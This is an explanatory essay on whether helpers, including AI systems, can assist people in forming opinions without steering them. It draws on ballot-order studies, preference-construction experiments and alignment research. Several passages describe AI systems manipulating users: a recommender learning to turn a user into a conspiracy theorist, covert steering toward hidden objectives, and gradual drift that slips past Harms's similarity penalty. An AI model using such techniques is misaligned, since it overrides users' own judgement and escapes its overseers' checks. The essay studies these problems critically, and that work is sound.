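# Can helping people form their own opinions be done without steering them?

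## What counts as helping and what counts as steering

People form many of their opinions with help from friends, doctors, lawyers and, increasingly, AI systems. The facts, explanations, questions and attention that help them can also push them toward a conclusion that the helper favours, or one that nobody chose. Whether anyone can help without pushing is a practical problem for people who support disabled adults or counsel clients, and now for people who build AI.

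Influence is any effect one party has on what another believes, wants or decides. Steering is influence that moves a person's opinion toward a particular conclusion. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgement. It is the clearest bad case of steering, but much steering does neither.

### Three helpers

Before an election, a voter with an intellectual disability may want a supporter's help to find out who is standing and what they would do. In *Time to vote* (2020), The Arc of King County, a disability organisation in Washington State, asked supporters how to help "without overly influencing", and pointed them to a plain-language voters' guide and a list of questions to ask candidates. Both are sensible tools, but whoever wrote the questions had already decided which topics a voter would hear about.

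A counsellor is talking with a client who is deciding whether to have an operation that 90% of patients survive. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures state the same fact. The counsellor could give both figures, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) notes, in discussing physicians, that one has to come first.

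The third helper is an AI system that knows far more about the subject than its user. *Use AI This Election*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a voter preparing for California's June primary by telling the AI model Claude his general politics and favourite political writers, then asking about the races. The voter supplies the values, and the AI supplies nearly everything else, including the judgement of which parts of a candidate's record are relevant to those values.

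All of these helpers have to choose what to mention, how to word it and what to put first, because time and attention are limited, facts have to be put into words, and speech and text come in sequence. Knowing more makes the selection problem worse. A helper that knows a great many facts leaves out almost all of them in any one answer, and the person asking for help will find it hard to notice what is missing.

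### Four senses of steering

Two people can agree on everything a helper did and still disagree about whether the helper steered, because the word covers at least four things:

- Effect: the person's opinion differs from what it would have been without the helper.
- Direction: the helper's way of helping moves many people the same way.
- Aim: the helper chooses its words in order to reach a conclusion.
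- Bypassing: the influence goes around the person's judgement.

The order of names on a ballot can have an effect and a direction without anyone having an aim. Before each election, California's Secretary of State draws the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates' names, so nobody chooses who is listed first. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used the draw as a natural experiment covering 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021, and found that candidates in every group studied gained votes from being listed first. First place raised the chance of winning a seat by almost nine percentage points for non-white women and by just under two and a half for white men. An earlier study of California city councils and school boards, reported by Kellogg Insight, found that in one election out of ten the first-listed candidate won because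 of being listed first. Within any one contest the effect also has a direction, because the same name heads the list for every voter.

In New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, the order of names on the ballot rotated from precinct to precinct. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) found that in 71 of 79 contests, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position. The order still influenced voters, but rotation spread the advantage among the candidates, so the effects roughly cancelled out across the city. This mattered for results because in seven of the 71 contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin.

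A shift of opinion in one direction is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a teacher with no view on the matter shows a class the measured lead content of the town's water, and nearly every pupil comes to favour new pipes. The pupils used their own judgement, and they moved the same way because the evidence supported new pipes. Such a shift requires that somebody's opinion changed, but it can leave some people unaffected, such as a pupil who already wanted new pipes.

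People often aim to lead someone to a particular conclusion and fail. In the encyclopedia's running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing while she plans to do another. He begins by giving her reasons, which address her judgement, but they don't change her mind.

Bypassing can occur on its own. Suppose the counsellor tells a lurid story about surgery gone wrong, only because it came to mind, and the frightened client refuses the operation, as the client would have done anyway after a week's calm thought. The story didn't change the client's opinion in the end, the counsellor wasn't aiming for any particular choice, and one client doesn't make a pattern. Something still went wrong, because the client reached the opinion through fear instead of thought.

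Bypassing is also the hardest of the four to define. Taken literally, it covers influences like subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but misses nearly everything people call manipulation. Defining it as any influence that does not work by giving reasons is too broad, because that includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs and dressing up for a job interview. One influential account, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the method nor the goal. Ballot order is a borderline case even of bypassing. The usual explanation is that voters with little information take the first acceptable name, which is as much a quick way of judging as a way of avoiding judgement.

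AI researchers sometimes define steering in one way and measure it in another. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user, but measures it by belief shift, which captures the AI's effect on the user and not its aim or concealment. Using belief shift is reasonable in such an experiment because the researchers gave the AI its hidden objective and know it is there. Outside the laboratory, the same measure would also count an AI's correction of a user's mistake as manipulation.

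### Beliefs, plans and terminal values

What the helper changes also matters. Someone might plan to buy fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities and she wants, for its own sake, not to be in pain. Philosophers call this kind of want an intrinsic preference, and AI researchers call it a terminal value. If she stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities, she will drop the plan but still want not to be in pain.

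The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this precise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences explains. In his model, a person assigns a fixed value to every complete way the world might be. The desirability of an option is the average value of the worlds in which she takes it, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. When she learns a fact, the probabilities shift and her ranking of options may reverse completely, but the values of the worlds stay the same. A change in terminal values is a change in the values she assigns to those worlds.

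Max Harms, an alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), an essay arguing that nobody has found a principled way to tell good counsel from manipulation. Harms has proposed, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for changing what a person values. Such an AI could still tell someone that the store is closed, which would lead them to drop their plan to go there. It should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. In Harms's own example, a road closure on his way home from work made him take a country detour but did not change his wish to get home.

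The line between helping and steering is clear when someone is told that a road is closed, but less clear when she hears a story about a pig farm. Such a story normally contains facts about pig farms, and a listener who comes away caring more about pigs may have discovered what she cared about all along. Jeffrey's model represents the difference exactly, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether helping or steering changed her mind.

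Another distinction concerns what views the person starts with. In *Supported Voting*, Khorasanee and Carter (2021) use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's division of voters with cognitive impairments. Some hold complete and coherent views but can convey them only to a few people who know them well. They need something like translation. Others cannot form or communicate a coherent political view on their own, but they may love music, say, or feel compassion for animals, and a view could be built from that.

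When a supporter only translates a preference the voter already has, an error means reporting a different candidate from the one she prefers. When the voter has not yet formed an opinion, there is no earlier answer to check the supporter against. Some critics therefore doubt that the resulting opinion is the person's own, comparing it to a suit, which is the tailor's work however well it fits. Khorasanee and Carter reply that the customer still chooses the cloth and the buttons. Many people without any impairment also have no opinion on most local questions, though they have values and know a few facts.

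### Ana and the bus fare

Suppose Ana is forming an opinion on her city's proposal to raise bus fares. Her opinion can range from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour), and it starts at 0. There are two relevant facts, both true. Fact A, perhaps that the money would keep a night route running, moves her by +0.5. Fact B, perhaps that many riders could barely afford the increase, moves her by −0.5. Whichever fact she hears second moves her only half as much.

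If she hears A and then B, she moves up to +0.5, then down by 0.25, and ends at +0.25. If she hears B first, she moves down to −0.5, then up by 0.25, and ends at −0.25. In both cases she has heard everything, and all of it is true, so the order alone decides which side she ends up on. This is called path dependence, which means that a person's final opinion depends on which experiences and arguments they met, and in what order.

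The result does not depend on the figure of one half. If the second fact carries a weight *w*, one order leaves her at 0.5 × (1 − *w*) and the other at −0.5 × (1 − *w*), so they agree only when *w* is exactly 1. If the later fact counts for more than the earlier one, the two results switch signs but still differ.

This example shows how the four senses differ. A helper who always opens with fact A leaves everyone like Ana mildly in favour, so there is a direction, even if the helper has never noticed the habit. A helper who opens with A because the city needs the votes also has an aim. Tossing a coin for each person to decide which fact comes first removes the direction, since the average comes out at 0, but the coin then determines each person's opinion. Whether the order bypassed Ana's reasoning depends on why the second fact counted for half. She may have been tired by then, or she may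 have judged, sensibly or not, that it partly repeated something she had already allowed for, in which case the discount was part of her own reasoning.

The numbers are invented, and the ballot studies support them only loosely. Those studies show that order can affect real decisions, but skimming a list of names is different from weighing two facts. The MIT Election Lab's *ballot order effects* notes that most such research examines only the first position, so the gap between first and second may be small.

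Ana's terminal values don't change in this example, but similar arithmetic can apply to them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay sketched an AI that can put a person through many experiences, each of which shifts how much that person cares about cats relative to dogs. Each shift is half the size of the one before (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on), so the first outweighs any finite number of later ones combined. Whoever picks the first experience therefore determines which animal the person ends up caring about more.

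### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on people's goals, and they usually treat those goals as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show what can happen when goals change. In one example, a user called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him some, the step scores −100 by his current preferences, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each later showing scores +100 by his new preferences. If training rewards the total score, the best policy over more than two steps is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward changing his mind.

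Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. It would also lock in whatever a person happened to want at the start, including, in another example from Carroll and colleagues, the unhealthy thought patterns that a user brings to a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence looks welcome. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise that Bob dreads at first and comes to love, many people would want the system to go ahead. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine whether the system ought to serve Bob as he was or as he would become.

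## Arguments that all help steers, and the replies

Three arguments suggest that nobody can help another person form an opinion without steering them. If so, it makes little sense to ask supporters, counsellors or AI systems to try. The arguments start from how people present choices, how people form preferences, and what people believe about free will.

### No presentation is neutral

The best-known argument that nobody can present a choice neutrally is in Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). It describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the food she thinks would leave them best off, order the food at random, order it to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own. But if the order changes what customers take, there may be no fact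 about what they would have chosen on their own.

The argument runs:

1. Anyone who presents a choice has to put the options in some order, describe them in some words and settle what happens if the person does nothing.
2. These features affect what people choose.
3. So anyone who presents a choice influences it.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. Most American employers with a retirement savings plan used to enrol only workers who filled in a form. Sunstein and Thaler report a study in which initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when workers were enrolled unless they opted out. Most of those workers also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Drivers buying car insurance also tended to keep the default. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and limited the driver's right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers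 paid for the full right. Pennsylvania's default policy included the full right at a higher price, and 75% of drivers kept it.

An employer could try to avoid steering workers by setting no default and making each of them choose. Sunstein and Thaler reply that some workers would rather not choose, and that forcing them to do so also affects how many enrol. More workers enrol than with an opt-in form, but fewer than with automatic enrolment.

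So the conclusion holds if "influences" means having an effect. But Sunstein and Thaler want to show that a form of paternalism is unavoidable, and they define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. A cafeteria director who draws lots has no such aim. *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) reports Mitchell's 2005 objection that this kind of paternalism is not inevitable.

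The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a crowded subway car to illustrate the difference between having an effect and aiming at it. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Similarly, a counsellor has to mention either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, but that does not entitle her to pick whichever will produce the decision she wants.

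Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would advocate arranging a cafeteria's food at random, and they may be right, because hardly anyone disputes that fruit is healthier than cake. But California does randomise the order of candidates on its ballots, because the state should not decide which candidate would leave voters best off. Helping someone form a political opinion is more like ordering a ballot than arranging a cafeteria. However, a helper can only randomise among options that somebody has already listed, so random ordering cannot add topics that the helper never thought to include.

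Sunstein and Thaler also claim more than their savings evidence supports. They suggest that, over a reasonable range of savings rates, many employees have no preference for an employer to discover. But they believe most employees would want to join the plan if they took time to think about it and didn't lose the form. If so, low enrolment under the opt-in rule may be partly due to lost forms.

### Preferences that form while someone is asking

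Psychologists have better evidence that people sometimes have no settled preference at all. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people reverse their preferences when the experimenter asks for them in a different way. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Each participant considered two bets:

- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
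- The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets pay an average of 9 chips, which is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 for the safer one and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 for the long shot. When participants chose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

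This pattern can cost people money. Someone who values the long shot at ten dollars and the safer bet at eight, but would rather have the safer bet, could pay ten dollars for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for eight. She would lose two dollars without playing either bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including people behaving oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted.

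The main explanation is that a question draws attention to whatever resembles its answer. A price is an amount of money, so people setting a price think about how much they could win, while people choosing think more about the odds. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

A road-safety experiment comes closer to political opinion. Respondents compared two programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. The researchers inferred from these numbers which programme each person favoured, and for only 4% was it the one that saved more lives. Two helpers could therefore give a voter the same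 facts but lead her to opposite opinions by asking different, reasonable questions.

The argument from these experiments runs:

1. If a person already has a preference, equivalent questions should get the same answer.
2. On many complex or unfamiliar matters, equivalent questions get different answers.
3. So on those matters the person often has no settled preference beforehand, and whoever asks the question helps to make one.

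The first premise is too strong, because someone might have a settled preference and report it badly. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps the participants had preferences all along and learned to report them, or perhaps they built consistent ones under pressure. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a voter deciding about bus fares, who gets one vote and no penalty for inconsistency. The argument also doesn't cover every choice. Slovic applies it to choices such as careers, homes and surgery, and Sunstein and Thaler concede that no framing would persuade most people to save 99% of their income.

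Within that range, a helper can't meet a standard of leaving the person's opinion as they found it, but some ways of constructing an opinion can still be better than others. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors help to construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously while avoiding domination, though he offered no simple guidelines. Slovic suggests that doctor and patient weigh alternative reasons until the patient has a rationale she can stand by. In the road-safety case, a helper could ask both questions and point out that the answers conflict. The voter would then have to decide which answer she agrees with on reflection. The helper has affected her opinion without picking a direction, except that one of the two questions still has to come first.

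### The argument from free will

Both arguments allow for a difference between good and bad influence. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, doubts that anyone can define that difference precisely. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), he traces the problem to how people ordinarily think about wanting.

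When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict each movement of the hand, but we can predict that the coffee will reach the mouth. Byrnes thinks we turn this mixture of surprise and predictability into a property of the person. The person wants the coffee, and the wanting seems to start in them, with no earlier cause. We think of our own desires in the same way. Any explanation of a desire then seems to make it less our own, which is why someone may feel slightly like a puppet when they learn that a hormone from an empty stomach makes them want food.

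On this view, if Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act back past her to Bob. The argument is then:

1. We call an influence manipulation when we trace the resulting act to someone else's free will instead of the person's own.
2. In doing so, we treat free will as a starting point that nothing else caused.
3. Nothing like that exists. Even a person's deepest desires have causes, including things that other people said.
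4. So the line between counsel and manipulation may have no precise definition.

Byrnes himself uses the word "may." He reviewed the formal definitions that alignment researchers have proposed, found none that solves his problem, and offers the conclusion as his current guess.

Byrnes adds that we tend to say "counsel" when we approve of an interaction and "manipulation" when we disapprove. People who become skilled at changing what others want rarely think of themselves as manipulators, and he points out that the famous manual is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Asking the person afterwards would not settle which word applies, since a successfully brainwashed person would be glad of it.

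Byrnes expects the distinction between helping and steering to weaken as AI systems get better at modelling people. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether she is letting the rocks express themselves, because she sees how each push moves them. An AI that could predict how each sentence would change a person's desires might see the person much the same way. If it were also pursuing some outcome, it could gradually shift people's norms toward that outcome and classify every step as helpful counsel.

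### Drawing the line without free will

A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that deception, at least, can be defined without free will. One party says false or partly true things that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. Every part of that description could be true of people whose desires all have causes. Byrnes answered that his account of free will was meant only to show that manipulation might have no precise definition, and that the case for pessimism rests on his review of the proposals. That seems a fair answer, but it means the free-will argument is weaker than it first appears, because it explains why a definition might not exist without showing that none does.

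The deception definition also leaves out many cases. Both facts Ana heard about bus fares were true, and an accurate story about pigs need not create any false beliefs.

Other commenters thought Byrnes was asking for too much precision, since people can tell noon from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. One offered therapy and life coaching as clear cases of acceptable influence, because the client consents to it. Another doubted that these cases are clear, since quite a few clients later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them.

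Even if clear cases are common, the vague border between acceptable and objectionable influence is a bigger problem with a capable AI than with a human helper. People mostly don't search for the exact point where influence becomes objectionable. An AI that is pursuing a particular outcome, and has to avoid whatever its users count as manipulation, has a reason to search for ways to influence them that they won't object to. That search would tend to end in the disputed cases, however few they are.

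Philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from counsel by looking at how influence affects a person's reasoning. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant. Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Massimo Renzo's more recent definition is that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Counsel, by contrast, would help a person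 respond to those reasons.

Neither definition mentions an uncaused will. They also suggest that Byrnes's point about prediction proves less than it seems to. A mathematics teacher can predict almost perfectly that a pupil who follows a proof will accept the theorem, and no one thinks that the teacher has manipulated the pupil. Whether the influence is manipulative depends on whether it works by helping the pupil see why the theorem is true. Better prediction is still dangerous, because it gives an AI more ways to change people's minds, including ways that use only true statements, but it can still be possible to distinguish help from manipulation.

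These accounts face a problem over whose standards determine what is faulty. In Noggle's version, influence is manipulative only if the influencer is trying to produce a belief or emotion they consider faulty, so a sincere conspiracy theorist who spreads falsehoods manipulates nobody. Others hold that the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact. To apply Noggle's version to an AI, we would need to know what the AI takes to be true. The other version would require knowing what is true, and people disagree about that on contested political questions.

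Accounts of manipulation based on reasons are even harder to apply to emotions and terminal values. To decide whether a story about a pig farm manipulates its listener, we have to know how much feeling the suffering of pigs deserves. People who disagree about that will disagree about the story, and these accounts give them no independent way to settle it. The accounts are also hard to apply to nagging and peer pressure, which can work without creating any obvious fault in what the target believes or feels.

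### Wentworth's argument from the parts of a mind

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he argues that intelligent systems solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and giving each part of the system its own goal. One part could often reach its goal more easily by taking over another and changing what it is working on. If this happened all the time, the system could never carry out a complicated plan. General intelligences do carry out such plans, so their parts must have some way of working together without overwriting each other's goals. Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same solution, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it. He admits that his argument does not show what the solution is.

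Byrnes replied with the example of someone who wants to wear a wet wool sweater in ten minutes. Only the hottest dryer setting would dry it in time, but that would shrink it. Byrnes argues that her mind has no separate part for drying the sweater that could delete her goal of looking nice. While she thinks about drying it, her other goals stay in the background and affect her thinking, much as the rest of a large painting affects how a viewer sees one corner. She wants a dry sweater only because she wants to look nice, so looking nice takes priority when the two conflict.

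Someone in the same discussion objected that people do lose track of the larger goal when they get absorbed in a subproblem, and keep working on it after it has stopped being useful. Byrnes agreed, but said that people usually notice later that they have failed at what they really wanted, and learn from it. The only lesson he drew for AI is that a system should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop ideas that would bother the supervisor.

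Wentworth's argument gives some reason to expect that a notion of non-interference exists, since something has to keep complex plans on track. It is less clear that this notion applies to a voter and her helper. The person drying the sweater can check each step against an overall goal, but a voter who is still working out what she cares about has no such goal for the helper to protect, or has several that conflict.

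### A prosthesis for thought

Some people need help working out what they value as well as how to get it. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued in 2009 that another person can help someone with an intellectual disability form an idea of her own good by acting as a kind of mental prosthesis. An artificial leg helps its wearer walk, but she chooses where to go. Similarly, McCarthy and Howard explain in *Supported Decision-Making* (2023), the helper supplies the cognitive tools the person needs to realise her own conception of the good. Silvers and Francis wanted a liberal society to respect unusual ways of arriving at values as well as unusual values.

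The obvious objection is that a helper, unlike a leg, has opinions. McCarthy and Howard quote Kristina Chew, who writes about representing her autistic son Charlie. He speaks very little, and she knows that she may misread him and that he may never be able to correct her. She worries most that, because he is hard to understand, people will be tempted to replace his voice with their own.

A stronger version of the objection holds that the result cannot be the person's own, however careful the helper is. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, make this objection to Martha Nussbaum's proposal that guardians should vote on behalf of people who cannot form a political view at all. They argue that a vote is a decision based on a judgement, and that a guardian who votes in someone's interests is not carrying out that person's decision. They also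 point out that the right to vote includes the right to vote badly, which a guardian could not responsibly exercise for someone else. But they apply the objection only to people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason. They accept that people with mild or moderate limitations may well make their own decisions with help, so the objection does not apply to most of the voters whom supporters assist.

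McCarthy and Howard accept that supporters should help, but they reject the comparison with a prosthesis because it preserves an ideal of people deciding alone. They see support as a collaboration, and think that its main safeguard should be against domination, meaning that nobody should have the power to redirect a person's decisions without regard to what she cares about. They set five conditions:

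- The supporter can justify the decision publicly in terms of the person's own outlook.
- The person has had a chance to contest both the decision and the supporter's role.
- Nobody can reasonably interpret her as contesting them.
- She has regular opportunities to confirm that this is the right supporter.
- She can refuse a supporter without giving a reason.

These conditions do not require the person to have had an opinion before the help began, or a will free of influence. McCarthy and Howard count a person's attachments, interests and dislikes as part of her outlook even if she has never reflected on them, so there is usually something to check a decision against. Doctors, advocates and social workers can also form their own view of what she cares about and challenge the supporter's interpretation. However, several incompatible decisions may fit the same outlook, and someone whom a supporter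 has won over is unlikely to contest the result. The conditions therefore protect people much better against a supporter who ignores them than against one who is very persuasive.

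## Definitions that compare the opinion with what the person would have thought otherwise

A persuasive helper can leave someone content with an opinion she would never have reached otherwise, so her contentment proves little. Several researchers have instead suggested comparing her opinion with what she would have thought without help, after very long reflection, or across the many other ways her life could have gone. Most of them have AI in mind, but the comparisons apply equally to a human helper.

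### What she would have thought without help

Max Harms built a no-help baseline into a formula in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), one of the proposals that Byrnes reviews in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it and shut it down. Harms wanted to reward an AI for giving people more control, but not for changing what they want, so he scored each way the AI might behave like this:

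score = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much the AI adds to a person's ability to get what she values through her own actions. Similarity compares two sets of probabilities for what she will value, one if the AI acts in a given way and one if it does nothing. Similarity is 1 when the two sets match and falls toward 0 as they differ more. Harms suggests e^(−D) as one version, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

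Suppose that without the AI, Ana is equally likely to end up caring most about night workers or about poor riders, and that a certain conversation would change the chances to 90% and 10%. Then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and similarity is about 0.69, so the conversation lowers the AI's score by 31%. Moving her just as far the other way would lower it by the same amount. The formula therefore measures the size of the effect on her, but not its direction, the AI's aim or whether the AI bypassed her judgement. It also penalizes changing her values without forbidding it. If the same conversation raised her empowerment by half, the AI's score would rise slightly, since 1.5 × 0.69 is about 1.04.

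Harms called the similarity term a stopgap. He admitted that it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought this understated the problem, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only changes to terminal values, so the AI would not be penalized for telling someone that a store is closed.

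Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. He had assumed that the AI would have to protect either what a person is trying to do now or what they would want after infinite reflection, and had overlooked the options in between. But he still can't use the idea, because he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AI care about a distinction as abstract as the one between terminal values and plans.

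The reply avoids penalising true facts, but it leaves most political opinions unprotected. Ana ends up at +0.25 or −0.25 depending on which fact about the fares she hears first, and her terminal values are the same either way. An AI could therefore choose the order to produce a particular opinion without being penalised. If the formula covered opinions too, it would penalise both orders, since each leaves her 0.25 away from where she would have been. The AI could then avoid the penalty only by saying nothing, which would not help her form an opinion.

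Choosing the order by coin toss still counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which uses the same baseline and covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They say an AI influences someone if it changes how likely that person's outlook is to develop in different ways, compared with an AI that always does nothing. A coin toss has no direction, since it keeps Ana's average opinion at 0, but it gives her an even chance of +0.25 or −0.25, where doing nothing would have left her at 0 for certain.

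It is also hard to specify what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Ana might have read the bus company's leaflet, or asked a neighbour who drives everywhere, and the baseline would then be whatever opinion she got from that source. Harms has accepted that his formula would stop an AI from defending people against manipulation by others, because without the AI the manipulation would have succeeded. The formula could even permit the intense stories about pigs that he wanted to rule out, if they cancelled some other pressure and brought the listener back to the baseline.

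To fix this, Harms suggests comparing the AI with a version of itself that freezes only for the present moment. The baseline is then roughly what the person values now, and the AI is free to help her fend off other people. However, this comparison would miss slow change almost entirely. If the AI moved Ana from 50% to 90% one percentage point at a time, each step would have a similarity above 0.999. Byrnes worries most about this kind of gradual change.

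Harms has since withdrawn the formula for a separate reason, after finding that its empowerment term could reward an AI for making the world terrible by most people's standards. Nobody seems to have tried the wider approach in practice. According to Wilbin, who published an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, essentially no benchmarks, training runs or empirical papers had followed.

### What she would conclude after long thought

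Byrnes considers a baseline that would leave room for growth, namely the conclusions a copy of the person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. On this definition, an AI counsels her if it moves her toward those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. In AI research, the idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

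Suppose that after long thought the order of the facts no longer matters to Ana. She decides that the burden on poor riders (fact B) deserves a weight of −0.7, while the night route (fact A) keeps its +0.5, so her considered opinion is −0.2. Telling her B first counts as counsel, because it takes her to −0.25, only 0.05 from that opinion. Telling her A first counts as manipulation, because it takes her to +0.25, which is 0.45 away. Unlike the no-help baseline, this baseline permits a great deal of help.

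This definition permits too much, though. An AI that knew where Ana would end up could deliberately choose the order of the facts to get her there, and both its effect and its aim would pass. A lie that left her at exactly −0.2 would also pass, and it would score better than telling her both facts in either order. Comparing endpoints can show whether someone reached the right opinion but not whether anyone deceived them, so a standard that rules out deception has to add a condition about the method.

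The endpoint may not exist. Byrnes wonders whether a person given infinite time would go mad, and for what fraction of the population ideal reflection would lead to true beliefs. A commenter on his essay accepted that a coherent extrapolated volition would separate help from manipulation if people had one, but thought they don't, because human desires contradict each other. If the consideration Ana met first kept influencing how she judged everything after it, she would have at least two possible endpoints, and judged by either one, the other would count as the result of manipulation.

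Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the philosophical view behind this baseline, which he calls idealizing subjectivism: what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He names three problems with this view, circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and all three apply to Ana. Somebody has to decide which conditions are ideal, such as whether she thinks alone or among friends, and that decision already depends on values. Different reasonable decisions may lead to different opinions. The baseline also treats her opinion as something to discover, when she may have to create it.

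Carlsmith concludes that the idealised self can't provide a privileged standard without some strong empirical assumptions. People can still be wrong about how to get what they value. They can also choose to give a hypothetical self some authority. Ana, for example, might decide to trust whatever she would think after a week of hearing both sides. But that authority would come from her choice, and another voter could reasonably choose differently.

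### The average of her possible selves

If reflection has many possible endpoints, a definition could use them all. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, sketches this in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, its 2021 report on getting an AI to answer honestly about what it knows. The report's methods cover only questions that a person can understand and that have clear answers. With them, an AI could tell you whether you will be safe and fed tomorrow, but not whether a conversation will subtly distort your values.

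The proposal starts with judgements that people can make. You ask the AI what happened to each version of yourself that might exist in 24 hours, then pick the one you would most trust to decide for you. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI then chooses its action by predicting what the last person in the chain would think of it. People outside a possible future judge it, so the AI gains nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please.

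Subtle manipulation could still go undetected. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them, yet you could inspect every stage of your reasoning and find no fault.

But you could have watched many other advertisements that day, and beforehand you had no reason to prefer one over another. Almost all the versions of you who watched something else think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. So the AI should consult all the possible selves whose situations looked equally good in advance, and act only if they approve on the whole. The AI can do this without understanding how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative. The method relies on manipulation being rare unless someone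 has selected for it.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay applied this to the AI that can change how much a person cares about cats relative to dogs. Step *t* shifts her by 1/2^*t*, toward cats (+) or dogs (−). After two steps she could be at −¾, −¼, +¼ or +¾. With more steps, the possibilities spread evenly between −1 and +1. If all of them count equally, the average is 0, so the AI may not move her overall, and whoever picks the first experience no longer controls the result.

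Now suppose there is just one big experience, which would move her toward cats by 1, and nothing comparable for dogs. The possible selves either have the experience or never do. With equal weights the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, so she moves halfway toward cats. But equal weights are only one choice:

| Weight on selves who have the experience | Resulting shift toward cats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
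| 50% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |

The shift always equals the weight, so whoever sets the weights decides how much she ends up caring about cats. The weights also determine the average in the symmetrical case, which would be +0.2 instead of 0 if cats got 60% of the weight at every step.

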